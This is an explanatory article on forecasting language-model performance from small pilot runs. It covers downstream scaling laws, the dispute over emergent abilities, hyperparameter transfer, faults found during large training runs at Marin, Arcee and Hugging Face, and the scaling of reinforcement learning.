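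The Apple team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted this law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. They then forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on a science quiz to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct law was off by an average of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7.

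Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy in one step from model size and training text, their average error rose to more than 30 points. The two results can be reconciled, because Krajewski and colleagues made a much shorter extrapolation, used a different formula, and fitted the law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, where accuracy had already begun to rise. A direct law seems to be the better choice when a developer's pilot runs are fairly large and already show some skill. When the pilot models are very small, the task loss provides information that the scores do not yet contain.

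A developer can also learn from models it didn't train by using *observational scaling laws*, which draw on the published scores of many existing models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few underlying dimensions of ability account for most of the differences between them. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a study that extracted such dimensions from about a hundred public models and found that they made reasoning and agentic behaviour (acting through several steps to complete a task) predictable. This method takes very little compute and includes models far larger than most researchers could train. However, the forecaster has to assume that the new model will resemble the old ones, and a developer with an unusual training recipe has little reason to assume that.

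Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network, NeuNeu, that predicts how accuracy will develop over the rest of a training run. They trained it on 144 public runs, which covered six model sizes and 24 sets of training text. For a new run, NeuNeu uses the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model being trained currently gives to individual tokens of held-out text. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the S-curve method.

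Hu and colleagues made the comparison easier for the S-curve by giving it the true loss at every later point of the run, so its 3.56 points of error came entirely from converting loss into accuracy. The conversion worked worst on unfamiliar families of models, where its error was about four times as large as on new runs of familiar ones. About 90% of NeuNeu's advantage came from a flexible method that used the run's earlier scores, and the other 10% came from the token probabilities. Adding only the average loss to the earlier scores brought no improvement.

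NeuNeu needs the first fifth of a run before it can predict the rest, so it can't replace a ladder. It could help a developer decide which of two runs to continue. Given the first 20% of both, it picked the one with the higher final score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-curve and 50% for guessing.

### How often there is a clean trend

Successful forecasts tend to involve benchmarks that improve steadily, and the others are easy to overlook. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 downstream tasks from the 2024 study that had trained 104 models on three datasets. Scores closely followed a straight line on only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, after a simple mathematical transformation of the loss.

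The other 28 failed. On some, the scores were too noisy to show a pattern or had no trend. On others, scores fell as the loss improved, or rose and then fell. On still others, scores stayed flat for a long stretch and then rose suddenly.

The 39% is not an estimate of how many abilities are predictable in general. A sudden rise counted as a failure in this study, even though an S-curve might have described it well. The largest model had only 6.9 billion parameters, so some tasks with no trend may have been too hard for all the models. The result is still a good reason to distrust a forecast for a benchmark that nobody has checked.

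Small changes in the set-up can also change the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in both that study and another large collection of runs, and the results differed on three. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores went up and down in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend from the first study was missing in the second only because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

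The format of a question can have a similar effect. Bhagia and colleagues scored their models by *ranked classification*, in which the model's answer is the option whose full text it assigns the highest probability. The more familiar format lists the options in the prompt and asks for a letter. Models of all sizes show steady progress under ranked classification, but they can't answer by letter until they have several billion parameters. A forecaster who tested small models only with the letter format could conclude that they had learned nothing about the subject, when the format was the main reason for their low scores.

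### Why the wrong answers matter

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) identify a further problem with multiple-choice tests. Whether a model gets a question right depends on the probability it gives to the correct option and on how it divides the remaining probability among the wrong ones.

Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 30% and the three wrong options 28%, 22% and 20%, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 40%, but it has also learned a popular misconception and gives one wrong option 45%. Its loss on the correct answer is lower, at 0.92 instead of 1.20, but it gets the question wrong. Over thousands of questions many such cases cancel out, but they may not cancel equally at every model size. To forecast the score, a researcher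 therefore also has to forecast the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers.

An obvious remedy is to use a loss that takes the wrong answers into account. Bhagia and colleagues tried one, and the table gives the relative errors in their forecasts for the 13-billion-parameter model. A relative error of 10% on a score of 60% would be 6 points.

| Benchmark | Error using the loss on correct answers | Error when wrong answers also count |
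|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.7% | 20.2% |
| HellaSwag | 2.5% | 10.5% |
| ARC Challenge | 17.5% | 19.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 11.4% | 6.2% |
| PIQA | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.7% | 2.7% |
| Social IQa | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 7.8% | 0.2% |

The change improved the forecasts for four benchmarks and worsened them for four. The forecast for MMLU, which had been the most accurate, became much worse. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation could still be right. The probabilities of wrong answers may affect the score but be hard to extrapolate from small models, in which case knowing the cause of the problem would not immediately improve the forecast.

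### The dispute over sudden jumps

In 2022 Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues reported that some abilities were absent in small language models and present in large ones. Scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. This pattern became known as *emergence*. It makes forecasting from small runs very difficult, because results from small models that show no sign of an ability give no reason to expect it in larger ones.

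Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. A ten-token answer, for example, might count as correct only if every token is right. If each token has the same chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is that number raised to the tenth power, as with the ten choices in a yolo run. As accuracy per token rises from 70% to 80%, 90% and 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 11%, 35% and 60%.

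The model's accuracy per token improves steadily, but its score stays close to zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, since a model that gets 3% of answers right will solve only one or two of 50 questions, and sometimes none. If researchers plot the accuracy per token instead, the jump disappears. Taking the logarithm, as OpenAI did in its forecast of GPT-4's coding performance, works for the same reason. The logarithm of the chance of getting a ten-token answer fully correct is ten times the logarithm of the accuracy per token, so it changes just as smoothly.

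This is a good explanation of many reported jumps, but the jumps still matter. A program with one wrong token in ten may not run at all, so a user would notice little benefit until the model was nearly perfect. The argument gives forecasters a quantity that changes gradually, which they can extrapolate before the useful score has moved.

The choice of measure also doesn't explain every jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that some jumps remain even with continuous measures. They compared models by pretraining loss instead of size, and found that performance on certain tasks stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, and then improved. If that is right, a forecaster whose small runs all have losses above the threshold can't find it by choosing a better measure. Someone first has to train a model whose loss falls below it, although later forecasters can then use that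 result. Lourie and colleagues also point to later work in which some improvements remained "stubbornly emergent".

The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests, because a jump in a score can come from strict marking on one task and from a real change in what the model has learned on another. Forecasters have difficulty telling these cases apart before the jump, since in both the score stays flat near chance.

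### How a smooth loss can hide a new skill

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) suggests how a real jump could happen while the loss falls smoothly. It examines why small models fail to learn some tasks even when they have enough capacity to perform them and see unlimited data.

They began with a simplified model that learns a mixture of tasks. Each task consists of *features*, or separate things to learn, and the model can hold only a limited number of them. They proved that the best solution is to keep the most useful ones, where a feature's usefulness is its importance to its task multiplied by how often the task appears.

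For example, suppose one task makes up 92% of the data and another 8%, and each task's features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's features then have a usefulness of 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.06, and the rare task's first feature has 0.08. A model with room for three features uses them all for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. A model with room for four also learns the rare task's first feature, which carries more than half of that task's total importance. The overall loss falls by 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.08 as the model learns the four features, and these drops don't show when the new skill appears.

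The model also has to retain what it learns about a rare task until the next example. In a small model, the updates from common tasks overwrite this learning. A larger model can learn the common tasks well enough that they stop producing strong updates, so it keeps its progress on the rare task and builds on it. Huang and colleagues tested this by keeping the total number of rare examples fixed and varying the gaps between them, and found that longer gaps hurt small models far more than large ones.

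They then trained real language models, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks: comparing symbols that had a hidden order, and modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The tasks appeared from about 1,000 times per batch to once every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions, and they could apply the rule to examples they hadn't seen. In the model with 20 million parameters, updates from ordinary text often interfered with the rare task, while the model with 1 billion showed almost no interference.

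The tasks were only three tokens long and the largest model was small by current standards, so Huang and colleagues present this as supporting evidence rather than a complete account of scaling. But the mechanism fits the forecasting problem well. Suppose a skill affects one token in every 100,000, and a larger model goes from guessing among 100 possibilities to getting all of those tokens right. Its loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to zero, which lowers its average loss by less than 0.00005. Marin's best forecast of the loss was off by roughly a hundred times that amount, so no realistic improvement in forecasting the loss would show whether a model had acquired such a skill.

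Huang and colleagues suggest putting more examples of the desired task into the training text. That may be cheaper than training a larger model, but the developer has to know in advance which skill it wants. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones miss* notes that the older argument over whether the jumps are real or a product of measurement is still unsettled.

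### Equal loss means similar ability only on similar data

The two-step method assumes that two models with the same pretraining loss will get the same downstream scores, even if one is larger and the other was trained for longer. Several research teams have found that this tends to be true, so a forecaster can use the loss as a single measure of progress and put models of different sizes on one S-curve.

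Loss predicts benchmark scores much better when the models being compared train on the same mixture of text. This is likely because models learn from a given mixture in much the same order, starting with what is common and useful. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, for instance, models learned the more frequent tasks earlier. Two models with the same average loss have therefore probably reached about the same point in that order. Their scores should match least well on rare skills, because a small model could equal a larger one's average loss by training longer on common material without ever retaining the rare skills.

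Models trained on different mixtures of data can have the same average loss but different benchmark scores. Suppose researchers test two such models on held-out text that is half web pages and half code. The first has a loss of 2.0 on the web pages and 1.6 on the code, and the second has 2.3 and 1.3. Both average 1.8, but the second is probably better at coding. A curve that converts average loss into a coding score would predict the same score for both.

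Lourie and colleagues found cases of this in models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both sets of models followed the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag score. When they measured it on code, the models trained on C4 seemed to do much better for a given loss. C4 consists of web pages with little code, so a model trained on it probably has to be stronger in general to reach the same loss on code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the held-out text reversed which training collection looked better. A developer comparing datasets could therefore pick the wrong one because of the text it used to measure loss.

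Krajewski and colleagues saw a more drastic effect when they trained models on C4 alone. Performance on general questions still improved predictably with compute, but mathematics and coding scores stayed at chance. A scaling law fitted to models trained on their original mixture, which included code and mathematical reasoning, would have predicted steady progress in all three areas.

A small amount of well-chosen text can raise a benchmark score, and the gain can depend on the model's size. Meta tried adding the official practice problems for GSM8K near the end of pretraining. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that this improved the 8-billion-parameter model's result by 24%, but the gain for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible. A forecast for the larger model based only on the smaller model's gain would have been far too high.

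The forecasts for Llama 3 and Delphi both used S-curves fitted partly or wholly to models trained on other data, which should have been risky. Using the loss on the benchmark's own correct answers probably reduces the risk, because that loss is more closely related to the score than the average loss on general text is. Some risk remains, since two models can assign the same probability to a correct answer but different probabilities to the wrong ones.

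### Which scores a developer can forecast

Some signs that a forecast may be unreliable are visible before the large run starts. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much a small model's task loss fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints. Benchmarks with larger fluctuations tended to have larger forecast errors for the 7-billion-parameter model, with a correlation of 0.82. This check takes almost no extra compute, and it would have given developers reason to doubt the ARC forecasts in advance. Krajewski and colleagues found that forecasts are fragile below a minimum level of compute, which differs by benchmark.

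Calculating scores from the loss therefore works best for broad tests with many questions, on subjects that are common in the training text and on which the pilot models already do better than chance. For such a test, with the data mixture fixed, a realistic error is about 2 to 4 points, which may be larger than the difference in score between two good recipes.

Nobody has shown a dependable way to forecast skills that the pilot models lack entirely, skills that depend on rare examples, or trends that reverse at a larger size. Smooth measures help with skills the pilot models lack only if those measures have already begun to change. Otherwise, a developer has to rely on results from larger models or on the judgement of people who have seen similar skills appear before. This is also true for qualities that no benchmark measures well, such as how a conversation with GPT-4.5 feels.

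These forecasts also cover only pretrained models. Bhagia and colleagues predicted scores for models that had not yet gone through later training, and Krajewski and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can change the relationship between compute and accuracy. A developer may forecast a pretrained model's score to within 2 points, then change that score by far more through further training before release.

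## Whether a full-size run behaves like the small ones

Every forecast from a ladder of small runs assumes that the large run will behave like them. But a large model has wider layers, trains for many more steps, runs on thousands of chips instead of a few, and needs different settings to learn well. Developers have fairly good rules for adjusting the settings, but they have more trouble predicting from small experiments which training recipe will work best at full size. Some faults also appear only during the large run.

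### Carrying the learning rate over to a bigger model

A learning rate that suits a small model can wreck a large one. Each output of a layer is a sum over the layer's inputs, so a wider layer adds up more terms. When training starts, the weights are random and the terms largely cancel. The updates don't cancel, because they push the weights in directions that line up with the inputs. With Adam, a widely used optimizer, each update moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, so

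change in output ≈ learning rate × width × typical input

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a typical input of 1, one update changes the output of a layer 256 units wide by about 0.26. In a layer 8,192 units wide, the same update changes the output by about 8, which may undo much of what the layer had learned.

In 2021 Greg Yang and colleagues proposed a remedy called the *maximal update parametrization*, or μP. It divides the learning rate of the inner layers by their width and adjusts the starting weights and the output layer to match. In the example, the wider layer is 32 times as wide, so its learning rate of 0.001 is divided by 32 and the change in its output returns to 0.26. The developer can then find the best base rate on a narrow model and keep it for a wide one. Yang's team tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.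 The larger model beat the original's published scores, and the tuning took about 7% as much compute as the pretraining.

The theory behind μP covers width. Yang's team found by experiment that the settings also carried over to other depths, batch sizes and training lengths, within limits, but weight decay did not transfer. Large runs usually train wider models on far more text than the pilot runs, so the theory covers only part of the change in scale.

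The alternative is to find the best settings in many small runs and fit a law to them, just as forecasters do with the loss. Larry Dial, who led the design of Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, gives an example in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026):

learning rate = 0.0876 × √B / (T^0.346 × W^0.345)

T is the number of training tokens, W the width of the model and B the number of tokens in each update. Doubling T or W cuts the learning rate by about 21%, and quadrupling B doubles it. For 18 trillion training tokens, a width of 6,144 and 46.1 million tokens per update, the formula gives a rate of about 0.00076 for the parts of the model that train with Adam. Most of the weights use another optimizer, with a rate 13/3 times as high.

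A law of this kind is specific to the training recipe that produced it. In Marin's formula, the best learning rate falls as the amount of text grows, and Wang and colleagues found the same in their ladders. But when Li and Liu fitted curves to StepLaw, a public collection of about 2,600 runs, the best rate rose with the amount of text. Part of the disagreement may come from batch size, which Marin's formula treats separately, and part from the optimizer. A developer who borrowed a law from a different recipe could move the learning rate in the wrong direction.

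Settings extrapolated from small runs have worked at a fairly large scale. *Open-sourcing CARBS* describes how Imbue chose settings for a 70-billion-parameter model. Imbue ran more than 400 small experiments that varied seven settings at once, including the model's shape, the learning rate and the batch size. The best values changed smoothly as the runs used more compute, so Imbue extended the trends, first to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens. Imbue reports that a curve through this run and the small ones accurately predicted the performance of the 70-billion-parameter model, which used 100 times as much compute as the 7-billion one.

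Marin's results are easier to check. Before the 535-billion-parameter run, the team trained two other mixture-of-experts models with about 10^23 FLOP each. One was the 129-billion-parameter model with the pre-registered loss of 2.252. The other, Snowball, had 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Dial reports that both finished within 1% of their forecasts with no loss spikes, so the first model's loss was off by at most about 0.02. This is a good result for a new type of model, though much less exact than the 0.2% error on Delphi's largest run.

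David Hall, who started Marin with Percy Liang, says in the *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) that the project's focus on smooth scaling laws and on settings that transfer lets the team "know almost exactly what model we'll be getting" before a run begins. That was too strong for the 535-billion-parameter run, at least early on, since the official scaling law's predictions were off by about 2.6% over the checkpoints that Li and Liu scored.

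Even with an accurate scaling law, the developer has to know how much useful computing its chips will do. Hall reports that the 129-billion-parameter recipe was in theory 6.7 times as efficient as Delphi's, but 3.6 times as efficient on the chips the team used. The small runs measured the improvement in learning well enough, but they did not reliably predict how the hardware would perform at large scale, which the deadline depended on. When the team designed its next model, it gave more weight to the speed it could get from the chips than to how efficiently each architecture learned.

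### Whether small experiments pick the right recipe

A recipe can train without problems at full size and still be worse than one it beat in small runs. Suppose recipe A has a loss of 2.30 at 10^20 FLOP and recipe B has 2.33, with an irreducible loss of 1.7 for both. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies A's excess loss by 0.80 and B's by 0.78. Their losses are about equal at 10^22 FLOP, and by 10^23 B has the lower loss, at 2.00 against 2.01. A developer who compared them only at 10^20 FLOP would have picked A.

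The best measurement of how often this happens comes from DataDecide, a collection of models that Ian Magnusson and colleagues released in 2025 to study the choice of training text. They trained models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, using 100 tokens per parameter. They then ranked the recipes by benchmark results at a small size and checked that ranking against the largest models. The ranking at 150 million parameters agreed with the ranking at 1 billion for about 80% of recipe pairs.

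That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, and the small runs used only about a forty-fourth of the compute of the large ones. But 25 recipes make 300 pairs, so about 60 of the predictions from small models were wrong. Many of these pairs were probably so close that choosing the worse recipe would make little difference. The differences between recipes were seldom just noise, though. Li and Liu calculate that, among DataDecide models of the same size, the recipe accounts for 99.2% of the variation in loss.

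DataDecide tested eight ways of fitting a scaling law to each recipe, which should catch the cases where the curves cross. None identified the better recipe more often than comparing the recipes at a single small size with the same compute. A likely reason is that each fitted curve adds its own error, which can exceed the small difference between two recipes. The largest models had only 1 billion parameters, so these results don't show whether the 80% accuracy would hold for a run thousands of times larger.

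In an earlier set of more than 1,400 experiments, Imbue tuned 21 settings at once, including the weights of 11 sources of text and three filters for web pages. One filter, which removed pages that a simple language model predicted poorly, seemed very helpful, but it made no improvement when Imbue tested it at a larger size. The company suspected that the search had picked up a chance correlation. With 21 settings under test, one or two will probably look useful by luck.

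Tests on small models can also understate the value of difficult text. Hugging Face points out that training on scientific papers from arXiv doesn't produce better models in practice and can make small ones worse, even though the papers seem like ideal training material. Imbue's search likewise gave low weights to arXiv, legal texts and question-and-answer sites, and the company thought these might be too complex for its small models to use fully. If so, a developer who relied on the small runs would leave out text that the large model could have learned from. This gives an experienced researcher a reason to overrule an ablation, though the researcher could also use it as an excuse to keep a favourite dataset.

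Small runs can also mislead because they repeat less data. A large run may go through Wikipedia several times, while a short ablation sees only part of it once. An ablation can therefore make a small, excellent source look more useful than it will be at full size, where the run will exhaust it. Imbue dealt with this by shrinking each source in proportion to the model's size. A model with 1 billion parameters could train on only 1% of the examples, and one with 3 billion on 3%, so the small runs ran short of good text in roughly the same way as the large one would.

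Which design performs best also depends on what the experiments measure. Imbue judged its models after fine-tuning and chose a deep, narrow design with 184 layers for its 70-billion-parameter model. Marin chose a wide, shallow design with 48 layers for its 535-billion-parameter model, mainly for training speed. The two are different kinds of model, so the results don't contradict each other, but it would be a mistake to copy either shape without sharing its purpose.

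A better formula may improve predictions of large runs from small ones. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, say that lessons from small experiments often fail to transfer to the largest runs. They attribute this partly to Hoffmann's formula, which assumes that extra text reduces the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. Their own formula, Farseer, lets that benefit change with model size. They trained about 1,000 models to fit and test it. Farseer predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model, more than ten times the size of the largest model used in the fit, with an error of 0.47%. Its average error over six test models was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for Hoffmann's formula.

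A developer could fit this kind of surface to two recipes and see at which sizes one overtakes the other. But an error of 0.5% would be too large to separate the recipes in the example above, which differ by about 0.4% at 10^23 FLOP. The fitting would also take a lot of compute, since the whole study used about 3 million hours on H100 chips.

Hugging Face's playbook advises developers to start from a published recipe that works and change only what they have tested. Each change that helps becomes part of the baseline for the next test. The playbook also warns that promising results from small ablations sometimes don't carry over to the full run.

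### Faults that small experiments miss

Some faults are so rare that a short run probably won't show them. While preparing the 535-billion-parameter run, Marin found that an error in a calculation split across chips could make the weights of the model's last layer collapse. Dial says this happened about once in 10,000 steps, and only in one run out of ten. An ablation of 2,000 steps would have about a 2% chance of showing it. The full run takes about 390,000 steps, so if it had been one of the affected runs, the collapse would have happened dozens of times.

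Dial considered such "unknown unknowns" the biggest risk. The team responded by using the new chips as heavily as possible in the month before launch and by looking through many plots by hand, including ones nobody had a particular reason to check. Similar attention uncovered the software fault in GPT-4.5's training, but Marin did much of its checking before the expensive run began.

A small run can also reveal a good deal about safety margins if someone raises a setting slightly above its planned value. Marin had applied its weight-size constraint to the embedding table, and in tests on a model trained with only 9 × 10^18 FLOP, the planned learning rate seemed fine. The largest spike in the *gradient*, the signal that tells the optimizer how to change the weights, was about 6 times the typical level. The largest spike rose to about 60 times the typical level when the embedding table's learning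 rate was 1.2 times the planned value, and to about 700 times when it was 1.4 times the planned value. The team removed the constraint from the embedding table.

Other faults depend on the length of training. Marin tried dropping a small penalty that keeps the model's raw output scores from growing too large. The loss blew up when models trained on much more text than is usual for their size, so Marin kept the penalty. A ladder of models trained for the usual length might not have shown the problem.

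Hugging Face found its most expensive fault only after SmolLM3's main run had started. It discarded the first 1 trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens of training and restarted the run. The team had noticed that the model's benchmark scores trailed those of an older, smaller model at the same stage. They had already tested most parts of the recipe, so they suspected *tensor parallelism*, a way of splitting each layer between chips. The chips were using the same random seed, which gave parts of a layer identical starting weights when they should have had different random ones. The team confirmed the diagnosis by training a smaller model with and without the split.

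A scaling law might not have revealed this bug. If every run in a ladder has the same fault, the loss is too high along the whole curve, but the curve can still forecast the large run correctly, and the developer ends up with a worse model. Hugging Face noticed because it had an earlier model to compare with and some idea of how good the new one should be. It then had to decide whether to accept the damage or pay to repeat the first trillion tokens of training.

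Arcee AI, an American start-up, trained two smaller models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, partly to test the data, architecture and software for its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). But in early training runs of Trinity Large, some of its 256 experts stopped receiving tokens and the model stopped improving, a problem the smaller models had not resolved. According to Atkins (2026) in *How Not to Blow Up*, the component that assigns tokens to experts drifted, then some experts became overloaded, and then learning stalled.

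The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* attributes the problem to the usual balancing method, which corrected every imbalance by the same amount regardless of size. With 256 experts, the corrections kept overshooting. Arcee made them proportional to the imbalance and smoothed them over time. Because it was short of time, it also introduced five other stabilising measures all at once. The full run then finished without a loss spike.

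Arcee took a large risk, since the run cost about $20 million, roughly half of the venture capital the company had raised. The run succeeded, but that doesn't show which of the six changes were necessary. A company with more time could have tested them separately, as Hugging Face recommends, but Arcee might have run out of time before it had an answer.

### What developers decide when a run goes wrong

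The best record of such decisions is the logbook of OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters that Meta trained on 992 chips in late 2021 and early 2022. Over about two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and to replace more than 100 machines. The loss also diverged several times. The engineers usually responded by returning to an earlier saved copy of the model, lowering the learning rate and continuing. They learned to choose the copy using internal measurements that tended to go wrong before the loss did. They also tried a simpler optimizer, but switched back when progress stalled.

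Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, from 2025, had a milder version of this problem. Marin reports that trial runs with 22 billion and 70 billion parameters had gone smoothly, so neither size alone nor the general design explained the loss spikes. Hall admits that the team "yolo'd the hypers", choosing the settings without a proper search. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one person kept the run going on most days.

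The team tolerated the early spikes because the loss recovered quickly after each one. A worse episode came between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps, and Marin resolved it by adding *QK norm* to the partly trained model instead of starting again. QK norm rescales the numbers that the attention mechanism compares so that its scores can't grow without limit. The finished model was fairly good, so the observers who had called the run doomed were wrong, though those who had said to carry on were not entirely right, since the run needed a change to its architecture to get through.

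Crashes are usually less serious than spikes. Training programs regularly save copies of the model, so after a hardware failure the run can continue from the latest copy. In *mai 1*, a set of notes on a Microsoft AI pretraining run, Lockwood calculates that the run took 510 hours on 8,192 chips, including 14 hours for restarts and 6.5 hours for repeating work lost since the last saved copy. These delays took up about 4% of the time and have little effect on how good the model turns out.

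The crash of Marin's 535-billion-parameter run, the Hero Run, seems to have been of this harmless kind. The run appeared as crashed in the public log on 24 September 2026, at step 58,020, with nearly 15% of training done. Dial reports that the model still finished pretraining on all 18 trillion tokens on 5 November, almost four weeks ahead of the date in Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Li and Liu noted the crash but don't give a cause. Hall had written three weeks earlier that hardware failures happened and that the system recovered from them automatically.

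Finishing a run of about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 25 times the compute of Marin's earlier large runs, is strong evidence that the recipe was stable at that size, but it isn't evidence that the loss forecast was accurate. The team also changed the recipe along the way, altering how tokens travel between the chips that hold the experts, updating the mixture of training text, and lengthening the passages the model reads from about 4,000 tokens to 65,000.

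Losses on different text aren't comparable, so Open Athena, the organisation behind Marin, had good reason to state its forecast as a score on Paloma, a fixed benchmark of held-out text.

It is unclear whether this trouble will become rarer as developers gain experience. *notes on pretraining parallelisms*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, asks whether runs fail in a handful of ways that a laboratory can learn to avoid, or in new ways at every scale. The unnamed practitioner it relies on expected new failures to keep appearing, particularly in the low-level arithmetic. That is one person's opinion, and Marin's progress from a troubled run in 2025 to a smooth and much larger one in 2026 suggests the opposite. But the 2026 run used only about a two-hundredth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

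### Comparing whole loss curves

Engineers watching a large run have to judge whether an odd-looking loss curve is a problem. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure this.

One method compares whole loss curves instead of only the final losses. The raw curves of a small and a large run look different because the runs have different lengths and end at different losses. Researchers therefore rescale both curves, measuring progress as a fraction of the run and loss relative to its final value. Suppose one model finishes at a loss of 2.60 and a larger one at 2.20. If their losses halfway through were 2.86 and 2.42, both were 10% above their final values. When these percentages match throughout training, the rescaled curves lie on top of each other, which researchers call *collapse*.

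Shikai Qiu and colleagues had reported collapse in 2025. Bergsma and colleagues tested whether it still occurs when width, depth, learning rate, batch size and weight decay all change together, as they do when developers scale models in practice. They found that the curves collapsed only when the settings were the best ones for the amount of training text. Developers can therefore also use collapse to check during a run whether the settings have transferred properly, instead of paying for the whole run to find out from the final loss.

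A departure from the shared curve during a run is an early warning of trouble. Suppose a third, larger model is added to the example, with a forecast final loss of 2.00. Its loss should be about 2.20 halfway through. If it is 2.26, something has probably gone wrong, even though the curve is still falling and looks healthy by itself. Engineers therefore no longer have to rely only on their sense of what a normal curve looks like.

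The same regularity can reduce the compute needed for tuning. Wang and colleagues found that settings that look best halfway through a run can fall behind by the end. A developer who knows the normal shape of the curve can estimate where a run is heading and stop unpromising runs early. Bergsma and colleagues used these methods to train the Celerity family of models, which they describe as competitive.

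This method replaces some of the judgement in monitoring a run. It relies on a forecast of the final loss, which isn't known until the end, so a gap between the curves may mean that the forecast was wrong and the run is fine. A planned change in the training text can also bend the curve. If every run shares a bug, the curves may match perfectly despite it, as could have happened with a ladder built with SmolLM3's faulty software. The measurement can show that a large run has stopped behaving like the small ones, but an engineer still has to find the reason and decide whether to continue, change something or start again.

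## Whether reinforcement learning can be forecast from small runs

Reinforcement learning can greatly change a pretrained model's scores, but it used to be a small part of training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour) of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. That was 3.75% of the compute used in pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. Khatri and colleagues write that the method for scaling up reinforcement learning "remains more art than science".

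When developers train a model to reason, it attempts each problem several times and a program checks the answers. The next update makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Researchers track the average pass rate over many problems.

### Why this stage is harder to forecast

A pass rate can't go above 100%, and it often levels off well below that. It also tends to rise unevenly, because a model learns only from problems that it solves on some attempts and fails on others. If it makes 16 attempts at a problem and all of them fail or all succeed, no attempt is better than another, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt fails all 16 about 85% of the time, and one with a 99% chance succeeds on all 16 equally often. Problems with success rates well between these extremes almost always contribute to the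 update.

Developers choose pretraining text before the run, but in reinforcement learning the model produces its own training material, which changes as the model does. An early difference between two runs can therefore affect everything they learn later. Reward curves are also noisy. Zhao and colleagues found that the best curve-fitting method, which did well on loss curves, predicted reward curves only slightly better than repeating the last value.

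Results also depend on the starting model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 12 billion on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse.

When a program can't check an answer, such as advice or an essay, developers often train another model to predict which answers people prefer and use its ratings as the reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) explains that too much training against these ratings can eventually make the answers themselves worse. It proposes a scaling law that accounts for how much preference data went into the rating model. The law held across several training methods and model sizes, but the tests used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges.

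### An S-curve for the pass rate

Khatri and colleagues made the main attempt at a law for this stage. They found that an S-curve fitted pass rates more reliably than a power law did:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, R0 is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81 times as much compute if B is 1 and nine times as much if B is 2.

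The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The team held back 1,000 problems and measured the pass rate on them every 100 steps. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because including them made it less stable.

"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" reports a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, its longest. The paper fits a curve of performance against compute to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the second half of the run followed that curve closely. It also fits a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a run with Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, and extrapolates to 45,000.

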